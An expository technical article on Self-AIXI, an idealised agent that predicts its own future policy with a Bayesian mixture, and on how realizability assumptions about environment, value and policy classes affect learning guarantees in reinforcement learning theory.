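# Agents uncertain about their own future policy, and when the policies they consider include an optimal one

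## An agent that predicts its own actions

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions, receives observations and rewards, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. Its policy is the rule by which it picks its actions. Most theories of such agents allow the agent to be uncertain about its environment but not about its own policy. A self-predicting agent holds a probability distribution over the environments it might be in and another over the policies it might turn out to follow, and it revises both as actions and observations accumulate.

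Few decision-makers know their own policy, since that would mean knowing what they would do after every possible course of events. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) suggest that this is arguably true of human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following. The standard formal model is an agent named Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). Self-AIXI is an idealisation that no computer could run in its full generality.

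### Histories, policies and value

At each step t, the agent takes an action a from a finite set, and the environment then returns a percept e, consisting of an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1. The history h is the record of actions and percepts so far. A policy π gives the probability π(a | h) of each action after each history, and an environment ν gives the probability ν(e | h a) of each percept after each history and action. The probability of a history when π acts in ν is the product of the probabilities that π gives to its actions and ν gives to its percepts.

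Textbook reinforcement learning usually makes the Markov assumption that the next percept depends only on the current state and the action. The general theory does not (Aslanides, 2016, *AIXIJS*), so an environment may respond to something the agent did a million steps ago. It may also contain traps, which are states with poor rewards and no way out.

Reward that comes sooner counts for more. Kim and Lee (2026), whose *A Model-Free Universal AI* has a clean statement of the setting, use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and define the return from step t onwards as

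R_t = (1−γ) (r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …).

The factor 1−γ keeps the return between 0 and 1, and a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of exactly 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 now and nothing afterwards gives a return of 0.1. The first 44 steps then account for 99 per cent of the total weight.

The value V^π_ν(h) is the expected return from history h onwards when π picks the actions and ν produces the percepts. The action value Q^π_ν(h, a) is the expected return when the next action is a and π picks the actions after that. Each determines the other through the Bellman equations:

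V^π_ν(h) = Σ_a π(a | h) Q^π_ν(h, a)

Q^π_ν(h, a) = Σ_e ν(e | h a) [(1−γ) r + γ V^π_ν(h a e)]

In the first line, the value of a history is the average of its action values, weighted by the policy's probabilities. In the second, an action's value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the resulting history, averaged over the possible percepts. Catt and colleagues omit the factor 1−γ from the second equation, but their normalisation requires it. The optimal value V*_ν(h) is the highest value that any policy achieves from h, and an optimal policy for ν is one that achieves it.

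### Planning against a mixture of environments

If the agent knew ν, finding a good policy would be a matter of computation alone. In the case of interest it does not know ν. Let M, the environment class, be a countable set of environments, and give each member a positive prior weight w(ν), with the weights summing to 1. The mixture environment ξ predicts each percept by averaging the members' predictions under the current weights:

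ξ(e | h a) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) ν(e | h a)

When a percept arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each ν by ν(e | h a) / ξ(e | h a). An environment gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the average, ξ(e | h a), and loses weight if it gave a lower one. The mixture ξ is itself an environment, because it assigns a probability to every percept after every history and action. Value and optimal policy are therefore defined for ξ as they are for any single ν.

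For a given sequence of actions, the probability that ξ gives to a sequence of percepts is the prior-weighted sum of the probabilities that the members of M give it. The terms of this sum are non-negative, so ξ gives every sequence at least w(ν) times the probability that ν gives it. This property is called dominance. In general, one rule dominates another if, for some constant c > 0, the first gives every history at least c times the probability that the second gives it. The same c must work for histories of every length, so dominance is a much stronger condition than avoiding zero probabilities. If the true environment is in M, dominance ensures that Bayesian predictions converge to the truth.

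A policy that is optimal for ξ is Bayes-optimal, and its symbol is π*_ξ. Its values satisfy a variant of the Bellman equations in which a maximum takes the place of the average over actions:

V*_ξ(h) = max_a Q*_ξ(h, a)

Q*_ξ(h, a) = Σ_e ξ(e | h a) [(1−γ) r + γ V*_ξ(h a e)]

The V* on the right of the second line contains another maximum, which contains another, and so on. To choose the present action, the agent has to work out the best next action after every percept that might follow, then the best action after every percept that might follow that one. Aslanides writes this out as one long expression in which maxima over actions alternate with sums over percepts. The expression grows quickly. With only two actions and two possible percepts, an agent that looks ahead the 44 steps that matter when γ = 0.9 has to consider 4^44, or about 3 × 10^26, action-percept sequences.

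AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the Bayes-optimal agent when M is the class of all computable environments. Its prior gives each environment ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that specifies ν, so simpler environments start with more weight. No algorithm computes K in general, so the prior alone makes AIXI incomputable. Kim and Lee, among others, use the name AIXI for π*_ξ with any class and prior. This looser use causes no problem here because the agent plans the same way in every case.

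### A mixture of policies

Nothing in the construction of ξ depends on its being about percepts. Let P, the policy class, be a countable set of policies with positive prior weights ω(π). The mixture policy ζ predicts the agent's next action:

ζ(a | h) = Σ_π ω(π | h) π(a | h)

When the agent takes an action a, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each policy π by π(a | h) / ζ(a | h). The agent updates ζ on its own actions just as it updates ξ on percepts.

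Suppose P contains two policies, "always left" and "fair coin", each with a prior weight of 1/2. At the start, ζ gives left a probability of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.75. The agent goes left. Because "always left" gave this action probability 1 and "fair coin" gave it 0.5, their weights become 2/3 and 1/3, and the predicted probability of another left rises to 5/6. After the agent goes left again, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2, and the predicted probability of a third left is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. After ten lefts in a row, "always left" would have a weight of 1024/1025. A single right at any point would permanently reduce that weight to zero.

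The same class shows how dominance differs from mere open-mindedness. ζ dominates "always left" because that policy is in P with prior weight one half, so ζ gives any run of lefts a probability of at least one half. The policy "always right" is outside the class, and ζ gives n rights in a row a probability of ½ × (½)^n. This is positive for every n, so ζ never rules out such a run. But it shrinks towards zero as n grows, while "always right" gives the run probability 1. No fixed c bounds the ratio between the two probabilities for every n, so ζ does not dominate "always right".

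The theory relies more on dominance than on the explicit average, so Wyeth and colleagues let ζ be any member of P that dominates all the others, whether or not it is built as a weighted sum. They treat ξ the same way.

### Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI combines the two mixtures. Its action values come from the equations for AIXI, with ζ's prediction in place of the maximum:

V^ζ_ξ(h) = Σ_a ζ(a | h) Q^ζ_ξ(h, a)

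Q^ζ_ξ(h, a) = Σ_e ξ(e | h a) [(1−γ) r + γ V^ζ_ξ(h a e)]

The Self-AIXI policy π_S then takes an action with the highest value:

π_S(h) ∈ argmax_a Q^ζ_ξ(h, a)

This is Wyeth and colleagues' definition, specialised to a constant discount factor. They write the action value as a single sum over all possible futures, in which ξ gives the probability of each percept from the present step on and ζ gives the probability of each action from the next step on. This is one-step lookahead, because the agent optimises only its present action and predicts its later actions as it predicts events in its environment. Kim and Lee describe the procedure as a simulation in which the agent's model of itself interacts with its model of the environment.

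This numerical example follows the agent that has gone left twice through one full cycle, with γ = 0.9. Suppose it went left because ξ assigned a high probability to left giving a reward of 1 and right giving 0. Suppose also that it has just learned from its second observation that, from now on, right gives 1 and left gives 0.

The agent starts with ζ, its forecast of its own actions, which gives a weight of 0.8 to "always left" and 0.2 to "fair coin". From here on, "always left" will earn nothing and "fair coin" will earn 0.5 a step on average. If the agent did what ζ predicts, its value would be 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

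Next the agent compares the two actions. Going right would refute "always left" and leave only "fair coin", so the value of right is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Going left would earn nothing now and lower the weight on "fair coin" from 1/5 to 1/9, so the value of left is 0.9 × 1/9 × 0.5 = 0.05. In both calculations, the agent treats the action it is considering as evidence about its later actions. The definition above includes this update, but one equation in the paper by Catt and colleagues omits it, which Wyeth and colleagues think was probably an accident.

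So the agent goes right and receives its reward. It then updates ξ on the percept and ζ on the action. "Fair coin" now has all the weight, so ζ gives each action a probability of one half at the start of the next cycle.

The best action value, here 0.55, can never fall below the value of following ζ, here 0.1, because a maximum is never smaller than an average of the same numbers. The agent takes the better action and ζ learns from it, so in this case the next forecast starts from a baseline of 0.5 instead of 0.1. Catt and colleagues describe Self-AIXI as predicting its own small improvements. At each step, the agent evaluates the behaviour it expects of itself and improves on it by one action, which becomes evidence for the next evaluation. Reinforcement learning has long used this pattern, called policy iteration, though usually with a table or a neural network instead of Self-AIXI's Bayesian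 mixture.

From this point on, however, the agent acts optimally. Right has an action value of 0.55 and left has 0.45, so the agent goes right at every step and collects the full reward, for a true value of 1. Yet ζ keeps predicting a coin flip, because "always right" is not in P and no amount of evidence can give weight to a policy that started with none. This permanent error is harmless here because going right gives more immediate reward than going left and the choice doesn't affect the rewards available later. In an environment where a good first move is rewarded only if certain moves follow it, a wrong forecast of those later moves could make the first move look worthless.

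### What the self-model is for

Catt and colleagues want such an agent because planning wastes computation. A pure planner such as AIXI searches through possible futures to pick an action, receives a percept, and then searches again without reusing the earlier search. Learning stores improvements to a policy in a model's parameters, where they can be reused. AlphaZero and MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing programs, combine the two. They search ahead and also train a network to predict the moves that the search recommends, so that later searches take less computation and give better results. This training is called distillation, and Catt and colleagues observe that its justification has been largely heuristic. Self-AIXI is the extreme case of distillation, because it does no search beyond the present action and has to store whatever it has worked out about good behaviour in ζ.

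How much computation this saves depends on how the agent estimates the action values. Computed exactly, the sum over futures in Q^ζ_ξ has as many terms as AIXI's planning problem. But the sum is an expectation with no maxima inside it, so the agent can estimate it by sampling. It fixes the first action, lets ζ and ξ generate the next 44 steps, records the return, and repeats. A thousand such runs give the average return with a standard error of at most 0.016, however many branches the tree of futures has. Nested maxima can't be estimated this way, because the planner does not yet know which later actions are best. Catt and colleagues make a similar point when they remark that values under the agent's current behaviour are typically easier to estimate than values under optimal behaviour. Self-AIXI is still not computable, because with classes as large as AIXI's, the mixtures themselves cannot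 be computed.

This approach turns building an agent into a prediction problem, which large language models are good at. Catt and colleagues see this as the main practical attraction, since a strong sequence model could stand in for both ξ and ζ. They also argue that people can inspect and verify a separate model of the agent's own policy, which would be useful for safety. But they concede that the guarantees and the claim to interpretability no longer hold once a black-box predictor replaces the Bayesian mixture. A language model is such a predictor, so using one would undermine the safety argument.

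In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) arrive at self-prediction differently, by considering agents that live among other agents. If the others are forming predictions about an agent, it cannot predict them well without predicting what they will predict, and that requires a prediction of itself. Meulemans et al. use the term self-prediction for any agent that predicts its own actions along with its percepts, and they class Self-AIXI as the single-agent, "decoupled" case. The label is apt because Self-AIXI has separate priors over policies and environments, and what it learns about one has no bearing on the other.

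### The question of the two classes

AIXI is Bayes-optimal by definition, whatever M contains. But Self-AIXI maximises only over its current action and relies on ζ to predict its later ones, so any claim that it does well needs a proof. The natural standard is that, on the histories Self-AIXI itself produces, the gap between the value it achieves in ξ and the Bayes-optimal value V*_ξ should shrink to zero. Catt and colleagues give a theorem to this effect, and they list among its limitations that π_S must itself belong to P. They did not construct a class for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues later did, using a reflective oracle, which answers questions about programs that may themselves consult the oracle.

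The requirement is harder to meet than it looks because π_S depends on ζ, which depends on P. If we find out what the agent does and then add that policy to P, the addition may change what the agent does. The class containing "always left" and "fair coin" was clearly too small, but we don't yet know how large it needed to be, or whether including the agent's own policy would have been enough. What must P and M contain for this agent to end up acting optimally?

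## What realizability assumptions do in reinforcement learning

Realizability is the assumption that what a learner has to learn is in its initial class of candidates. For a Bayesian agent learning about its environment, this means that the true environment, μ, is in the class M and has prior weight w > 0. A short proof then gives a limit on the agent's total prediction error.

### A bound on total prediction error

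By dominance, ξ gives every sequence of n percepts at least w times the probability that μ gives it. The ratio of μ's probability to ξ's is therefore at most 1/w, and its logarithm is at most ln(1/w). This holds for every sequence, so it also holds on average over the sequences that μ produces. The probability of a sequence is a product of one-step probabilities, which makes the logarithm of the ratio a sum with one term per step. Averaging it gives

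E[D_1] + E[D_2] + … + E[D_n] ≤ ln(1/w)

D_t = Σ_e μ(e | h a) ln( μ(e | h a) / ξ(e | h a) )

where h is the history before step t and a is the action at step t. D_t is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two forecasts, a standard measure of forecasting error in units called nats. It is zero when ξ and μ agree and positive when they differ. Since n does not appear on the right-hand side, the expected errors over an unlimited future add up to a finite amount, whichever policy picks the actions.

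AIXI gives a prior weight of 2^−100 to an environment whose shortest program is 100 bits long. If that environment is the true one, AIXI's total expected prediction error is at most 100 × ln 2, or 69.3 nats. Forecasting a 71 per cent chance of heads for a fair coin is an error of about 0.1 nats, so the expected number of steps with an error at least that large is at most about 693, and those steps can come at any time.

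The same algebra applies to ζ and the agent's own actions if the agent's policy is in P. In the class from the previous section, "always left" and "fair coin" each have a weight of one half. If the agent always goes left, ζ's total error is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If the agent always goes right, which no policy in the class does, ζ's error is 0.69 nats at every step after the first.

### Merging along the agent's own path

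A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 rules out small one-step errors adding up to a large error about the distant future. For a fixed policy π, μ and ξ each determine a probability for every event in the agent's future. Dominance guarantees that every event with probability zero under ξ also has probability zero under μ. Under this condition, the two sets of probabilities merge with probability 1 under μ, meaning that the largest difference between them over all future events tends to zero as the history grows. Because returns lie between 0 and 1, V^π_ξ and V^π_μ cannot differ by more than this, so the estimated value of the agent's actual policy converges to its true value.

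The theorem covers only on-policy histories, since both sets of probabilities assume that π picks the actions. Suppose that left always gives a reward of 0.6, while right always gives 1 in one environment and always gives 0 in another. The agent gives the first environment a prior weight of 0.05, and γ is 0.9. Trying right once and then keeping to the better action is worth 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.563, which is less than the 0.6 from going left. So the Bayes-optimal agent goes left. Both environments give 0.6 for that action, so its beliefs don't change and it goes left at every later step too. It predicts every reward perfectly from the start. But if right would in fact have given 1, the agent still earns 0.6 forever, because no percept ever corrects its belief that right probably gives 0.

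An agent therefore needs more than μ in M to act well. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* calls a policy self-optimizing if its average reward approaches the optimum in every member of M as the agent's lifetime grows. Some classes have no such policy. For example, if the first action permanently determines whether the agent gets full reward or none, and two members of M differ in which action leads to which outcome, every policy does badly in at least one of them.

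Hutter proves that the Bayes-optimal policy is self-optimizing whenever any policy is. A policy's value in ξ is the weighted average of its values in the environments in M, and the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest such average. Its shortfall from the optimum, averaged over M with the same weights, is therefore no larger than any other policy's. If another policy's average shortfall is 0.001, the Bayes-optimal policy's shortfall in an environment of weight 0.05 is at most 0.001/0.05 = 0.02. The theorem doesn't cover the agent that never tries right, because that agent discounts so steeply. With γ = 0.99, trying right would be worth 0.614, and the agent would do it.

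### Models and hidden rewards

Finite-sample theory studies how long learning takes, which results about convergence in the limit leave open. It usually assumes a Markov environment that restarts after an episode of H steps. The learner has to find, with high probability, a policy whose value is within ε of some target, and its sample complexity is the number of episodes this takes. An environment that depends on the whole history also fits this setting if each history is treated as a state. The number of states then grows exponentially with H, so the learner can't visit them all and has to generalise, using assumptions that depend on what it represents.

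One option is to represent the environment, as the Bayesian agents above do. Model realizability means that the true transition and reward probabilities are in the learner's class. This is enough for accurate prediction, but accurate prediction may barely help the learner find reward. Consider an episode of 20 choices between left and right, in which exactly one of the 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible sequences earns a reward of 1. The class has one model for each sequence, all equally likely at first. The bound on total prediction error is ln(2^20), or about 13.9 nats. An agent that confidently predicts no reward will nearly always be right, but it will still need about half a million episodes on average to find the reward. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, derive lower bounds from rewards hidden in this way, in environments whose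 transitions the learner already knows.

### Optimal values that are simple but hard to find

A learner can represent only values, without a model of the environment. Value-function realizability means that its class of functions contains the optimal action values Q*. An agent that knew Q* could act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value in each state, because each value already accounts for optimal choices afterward.

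In the best-studied case, the learner knows d features of each state and action, and Q* is a linear combination of them with d unknown weights. In ordinary regression, the number of measurements needed to estimate d weights grows only polynomially with d. But the learner can't measure Q* directly, because sampling an action's optimal value requires behaving optimally after that action, and the learner doesn't yet know how to do that.

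Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, prove that this difficulty can force a planner to make exponentially many queries, even with a simulator that it can query at any state and action. They construct environments with a huge number of actions, each labelled by a vector, and choose the vectors to be nearly perpendicular to one another. One action, unknown to the planner, is optimal in every state. Taking it gives a reward immediately and ends the episode. The other actions lead down a tree with no reward until the last step, where a random reward gives weak evidence of which action is optimal. The gap in value between the optimal action and the rest is exponentially small at the last step and grows by a constant factor at each earlier one, until it is at least 1/4 at the start. So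 the planner must either try a large share of the actions or take an enormous number of samples at the end of the tree.

Any planner that comes within about 0.07 of the optimum on all such problems needs a number of queries exponential in the smaller of d and H. With the corollary's parameters, the lower bound is the smaller of e^((d−1)/128) and 2^H, up to a constant factor. For H = 20 and about 1,800 features, that is about a million queries. The bound is weak for small problems, but it shows that linear realizability of Q* is not enough for efficient planning in general.

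An exponential lower bound holds even without the huge action set. *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs* (Weisz, Szepesvári and György, 2021) proves a bound that is still exponential, though with smaller exponents, once the number of actions reaches the smaller of d^(1/4) and H^(1/2). For a fixed number of actions, the paper gives polynomial upper bounds in several cases, including linear Q* with deterministic transitions.

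They also find that it matters where realizability holds. If the optimal state values and optimal action values are both linear over the entire state space, an earlier result by Du and colleagues gives polynomial query complexity when the planner knows all the features in advance. If they are linear only in the states that the agent can reach from its starting point, the exponential lower bound applies again. Assuming linearity in states that no policy visits therefore makes an intractable problem tractable, apparently because the features then carry information about which states are reachable.

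Self-AIXI calculates the values of its predicted policy ζ, not Q*, so a closer parallel is the much stronger assumption that the features represent the action values of every policy. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári report that polynomially many queries suffice under this assumption, and that this still holds with a small representation error ε if the planner may fall short of the optimum by about √d × ε. If the shortfall must be proportional to ε alone, the number of queries needed becomes exponential again.

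### Keeping the intermediate steps in the class

Many algorithms find Q* by starting with a guess f and repeatedly replacing it with its Bellman backup, which is the immediate reward plus the best value that f gives to the next state. A class can contain Q* without containing the backups of its other members. The learner then has to replace each backup with the nearest function in the class, and as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the errors accumulate over the horizon. Bellman completeness rules this out by requiring the class to contain the backup of every function in it.

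*End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (2026) states that completeness makes learning statistically efficient in the linear case, given sufficiently exploratory data. Completeness is an odd assumption, however, because a larger function class can violate it more than a smaller one, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) points out. In ordinary statistics, enlarging a class that is too small never makes it worse at representing the truth. The class containing only Q* is complete, because Q* is its own backup, but adding one wrong function whose backup is neither itself nor Q* makes the class incomplete.

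Completeness does not follow from the strong form of value realizability either. *Frozen Policy Iteration* gives an example with deterministic transitions in which the action values of every policy are linear but the function class is still incomplete. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) describes how a minor modification of the environment restores completeness.

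Bellman completeness does not help much without exploratory data. In the example of the reward hidden behind 20 choices, the class for each step could contain every function that gives value 1 to a single choice in a single state and 0 to all others. The backup of any such function has the same form one step earlier, so the class is Bellman complete, but the learner still has a million sequences to search. Even with enough data, computation may be an obstacle. *End-to-End Efficient RL* describes an apparent gap in the linear case between what the data determine and what known algorithms can compute efficiently.

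### Having an optimal policy in the class

The learner can also represent only policies. Policy realizability means that its class Π contains an optimal policy. This is a weaker assumption than value realizability. Jia and colleagues note that a class of functions containing Q* yields a class of policies containing an optimal one, since each function has a policy that takes its highest-valued action, but a class of policies containing an optimal one does not similarly yield a class of functions containing Q*. Policy realizability can also be more plausible, because a good policy may be simple even where the environment and its values are very complicated.

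But a bare list of policies gives the learner little help in exploring. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, prove this even when the learner has a simulator for any state and action and Π satisfies policy completeness, which is a stronger assumption than policy realizability. Policy completeness requires that, for every policy π in Π and every step, Π also contains a policy that at that step takes the action with the highest value when π makes all later choices. This closure under one-step improvement resembles the assumption that π_S is in P.

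For classes of 2^H policies with two actions, the learner still needs exponentially many samples in H to come within 1/8 of the optimum. The proof covers deterministic algorithms that return a member of Π. The environments are combination locks in which one wrong choice forfeits the reward, and the learner sees only an observation, not the state of the lock. States on the right path produce 2^H different observations, and states off it produce 2^(2H). With H = 20, a randomly chosen observation at a given step comes from the right path about one time in a million, so the simulator is nearly useless. By contrast, Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite a result showing that learners with a realizable class of value functions need only polynomially many samples under the same kind of condition on how widely policies spread over the states. This holds even with a weaker simulator that can return only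 to states already seen.

If the learner can instead start episodes from a distribution that covers the states its policies might reach, it can use a classic algorithm called Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (PSDP), which chooses a policy for the last step, then for the step before it, and so on backwards. PSDP needs only polynomially many samples under policy completeness, but with realizability alone it can fail even when episodes have two steps. The starting distribution may include a state that the agent never reaches in normal episodes, and PSDP may pick a last-step policy that does well there but poorly in the states the agent does reach.

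Krishnamurthy and colleagues left open whether a better algorithm could succeed with realizability alone. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (2026) shows that in general none can. If the starting distribution gives each state at least a fixed fraction of the probability with which any policy reaches it, the number of samples needed is still exponential in H. If it gives each state at least a fixed fraction of the probability of every single transition into it, the number is exponential in √H, which an algorithm achieves. This is an improvement, but still not polynomial. Most of the difficulty therefore remains even when the list of policies is known to include an optimal one.

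### Learning without assuming an optimal policy

Agnostic policy learning does not assume realizability. The learner has to find a policy whose value is within ε of the best in Π, however good or bad that best policy is. One motive is that realizability is hard to verify in practice, as *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes. Another is that even mild misspecification can make the guarantees fail, which is why Jia and colleagues call realizability fragile.

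With A actions, S states, H steps per episode and a worst-case policy class Π, the learner needs on the order of min(A^H, |Π|, SA)/ε² episodes to reach accuracy ε. Simple methods nearly match each term. The learner can play random actions and credit every policy that would have acted the same way, test each policy in Π separately, or learn about each state separately. With two actions and 20 steps, a random sequence of actions agrees with a given policy about once in a million (2^20) episodes. The 1/ε² factor multiplies the episodes needed by roughly another hundred when ε = 0.1.

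Some policy classes are much easier to learn. Jia and colleagues define the spanning capacity of Π as the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies can reach at any one step of a deterministic environment. One such class consists of the policies that go left in every state except one, where they go right. It may contain billions of policies, but for H = 20 its spanning capacity is only 21, since a policy can leave the all-left path at only 20 places. With a simulator, the spanning capacity determines the sample complexity up to a factor of about H × log|Π|.

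Without a simulator that can be reset to any state, a small spanning capacity does not guarantee efficient learning. The agent may never see the same state twice, and Jia and colleagues construct a policy class Π for which the number of samples needed grows faster than any polynomial in the spanning capacity and the horizon H. They show that learning is efficient if Π also has the sunflower property, under which each policy in Π departs from a small core set of policies only through a few states. Sherman, Koren and Mansour (2025), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of First-Order Methods for Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, instead assume that Π is convex and that a policy far from the best in Π always has a direction of improvement within Π. The second assumption is strictly weaker than the usual completeness and coverage assumptions, and together the two give sample bounds for three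 algorithms.

A good starting distribution is not enough for the agnostic learner either. Krishnamurthy and colleagues again use a lock, and add unreachable states that behave like the right path with the final reward reversed. An episode starts on the right path with probability 1/4, in a reversed state with probability 1/4, and off the path with probability 1/2, where the reward is a coin flip. The correct sequence then earns 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2 on average, as does every other fixed sequence, so the learner cannot identify the correct one from the rewards. If the learner can also return to any state it has seen, it can distinguish these cases. For that setting, the paper gives an algorithm with polynomial complexity for environments whose many observations come from a small number of hidden states, and the algorithm does not require Π to contain an optimal policy.

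Agnostic guarantees are of limited help with the question about Self-AIXI, because they compare the learner with the best policy in its class, and that policy's value may fall far short of the Bayes-optimal value V*_ξ.

### An agent smaller than its world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, argue that an agent that is part of its environment cannot count on realizability. Such an agent is smaller than the world it has to model. A complete model of the world would include a complete model of the agent, including the model itself, and the agent cannot contain all of that. AIXI avoids this problem because it is incomputable, and therefore more powerful than any of the computable environments it considers.

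Part of the Bayesian guarantee holds without realizability. For every candidate in the class, true or not, the mixture's total log loss exceeds the candidate's by at most ln(1/w), where w is the candidate's prior weight. A mixture can therefore predict nearly as well as its best member over a long run, but the agent's beliefs may never settle. Suppose a coin is fair and the agent considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 60 per cent or 40 per cent, with equal weights. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The surplus of heads over tails keeps drifting up and down, and whenever it reaches 10 in either direction, the odds are about 58 to 1 in favour of one of the two false hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant list this oscillation among the possible failures, along with poor calibration and wrong conclusions about hidden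 causes. They add that all existing proofs that AIXI acts well, as opposed to predicting well, assume realizability.

They object that AIXI assumes away the problem they want to understand, which is how an agent should reason about a world too big for it. They accept that a theory may use idealisations nobody could build, so they don't object to the amount of computation AIXI would need. They also consider whether a small agent could get around this by knowing the exact laws of physics and the initial state of the universe, which could have a short description. But a Bayesian has to know what each hypothesis predicts in order to update on it, and a small agent could not work out those predictions.

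When the world contains other agents, assuming realizability can be inconsistent as well as unrealistic. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and intend to prove it wrong, so no accurate map exists. Two rock-paper-scissors players who try to predict and beat each other face a similar problem. A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to what the other players actually do, and in these cases a theorist can't simply assume that it does.

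Reflective oracles address this part of the objection by putting agents and environments on the same computational level. Every agent and every environment is a program that can consult the same oracle, which randomises its answers where a definite one would lead to contradiction. An agent's hypotheses can then include worlds that contain agents as powerful as itself, so AIXI's particular reason for being outside its own class no longer applies.

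Reflective oracles avoid the paradoxes, but using them does little to help an agent that is smaller than its world. Demski and Garrabrant point out that agents built on reflective oracles still need unlimited processing power and know every consequence of their beliefs. Putting agents and their environments at the same computational level can therefore restore realizability in a theory of unbounded agents, but not for a physical agent smaller than its world.

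## Which policy must be in the class, and why simple classes leave it out

For a self-predicting agent, realizability can mean that the true environment μ is in M, that the agent's own policy π_S is in P, or that a Bayes-optimal policy π*_ξ is in P. The last two conditions are easy to confuse. Catt and colleagues assume that π_S is in P, while *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes the same framework as requiring an optimal policy in P.

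Suppose that both actions always give a reward of 1. Every policy is then optimal, so the class containing "always left" and "fair coin" contains an optimal policy. But if the agent breaks ties in favour of right, its own policy is "always right", which is not in the class, and ζ will never learn to predict it. The agent loses no reward from this mistake. Conversely, π_S can be in P without being optimal, because an agent that looks one step ahead may settle into suboptimal behaviour.

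The version of the condition that requires an optimal policy in the class comes from game theory. In the 1990s, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who plan all their later moves. These players' actual policies are Bayes-optimal, so putting those policies in the class is the same as putting optimal ones there. Self-AIXI optimises only its present action, so connecting its actual policy to an optimal one requires a theorem.

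### Which result needs which condition

Catt and colleagues prove a convergence lemma for each mixture. The lemma for ξ is an instance of Blackwell and Dubins's merging theorem and requires μ to be in M. The lemma for ζ requires the agent's policy to be in P. The forecasts of ζ then merge in expectation with the agent's actual behaviour in every environment, so the agent can learn to predict its own actions even when the true environment is outside M.

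By the central theorem on Self-AIXI, the agent's shortfall from V*_ξ shrinks to zero in expectation over the histories that π_S and ξ produce together. The theorem requires π_S to be in P, because ζ has to learn what the agent does. It also requires the sensible off-policy condition, which limits how much larger the expected shortfall may be after the agent's worst action than after the one it takes. It doesn't require μ to be in M, because the statement doesn't involve μ.

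The same result for histories from the true environment does require μ to be in M. If it is, then by dominance the expected shortfall under μ is at most 1/w(μ) times that under ξ.

Both results measure value by the agent's own beliefs. A further theorem compares how much reward Self-AIXI and π*_ξ would get in μ itself. It needs the extra assumption that, along the histories Self-AIXI reaches, ξ's predictions of what would happen if π*_ξ took over become accurate. Having μ in M doesn't guarantee this, because π*_ξ might take actions Self-AIXI never tries.

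None of these theorems assumes that π*_ξ is in P. The theorem on self-optimizing behaviour comes closest, since it requires P to contain a sequence of policies that approach the optimum in every environment in M. It also requires ζ to predict behaviour nearly as good as theirs, in that the value of ζ in ξ must come within a shrinking margin of their value after every history. Catt and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found interesting classes that satisfy these assumptions.

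### Classes with one policy, and with all of them

The simplest way to get π_S into P is to let P contain a single policy, π_0. Then ζ is always π_0, and the agent picks the best present action on the assumption that π_0 will pick the rest. For the agent to agree with π_0 after every history, π_0's action must always have the highest value when π_0 also makes the later choices. The values of π_0 then satisfy the Bellman equations for optimal values. With discounting, those equations have only one bounded solution, so π_0 must be Bayes-optimal. This method works only if someone has already solved the planning problem and put the solution in the class, and it leaves the agent nothing to learn about its own policy.

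Wyeth and colleagues mention the equivalent for games, which is for the players to consider only the strategies of one particular Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies, so these players' beliefs are correct and their best responses are in the class. In *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1996), the economist John Nachbar dismisses this solution because it assumes away the problem of how players reach an equilibrium.

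The class of all policies contains π_S, but it is uncountable, and no ζ can dominate every policy in it. Nachbar gives an argument that applies to any rule for forecasting a player's next action. The player can go left whenever the rule gives left a probability of at most one half, and right otherwise. The rule then gives each action the player takes a probability of at most one half. If the rule is ζ, it gives n such actions in a row a probability of at most (½)^n, so it does not dominate the player's policy.

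### Adding the agent's policy to its own class

Catt and colleagues point out that ξ is easy to add to M. Giving ξ weight w_0 and multiplying every other weight by 1−w_0 produces the mixture w_0 ξ + (1−w_0) ξ, which is still ξ. They write that the same logic applies to P, which must contain π_S.

The same logic applies to ζ, since ζ is the average of P just as ξ is the average of M. But π_S is the agent's response to ζ. Adding π_S to P changes the forecast ζ, which changes the action values and may therefore change the response.

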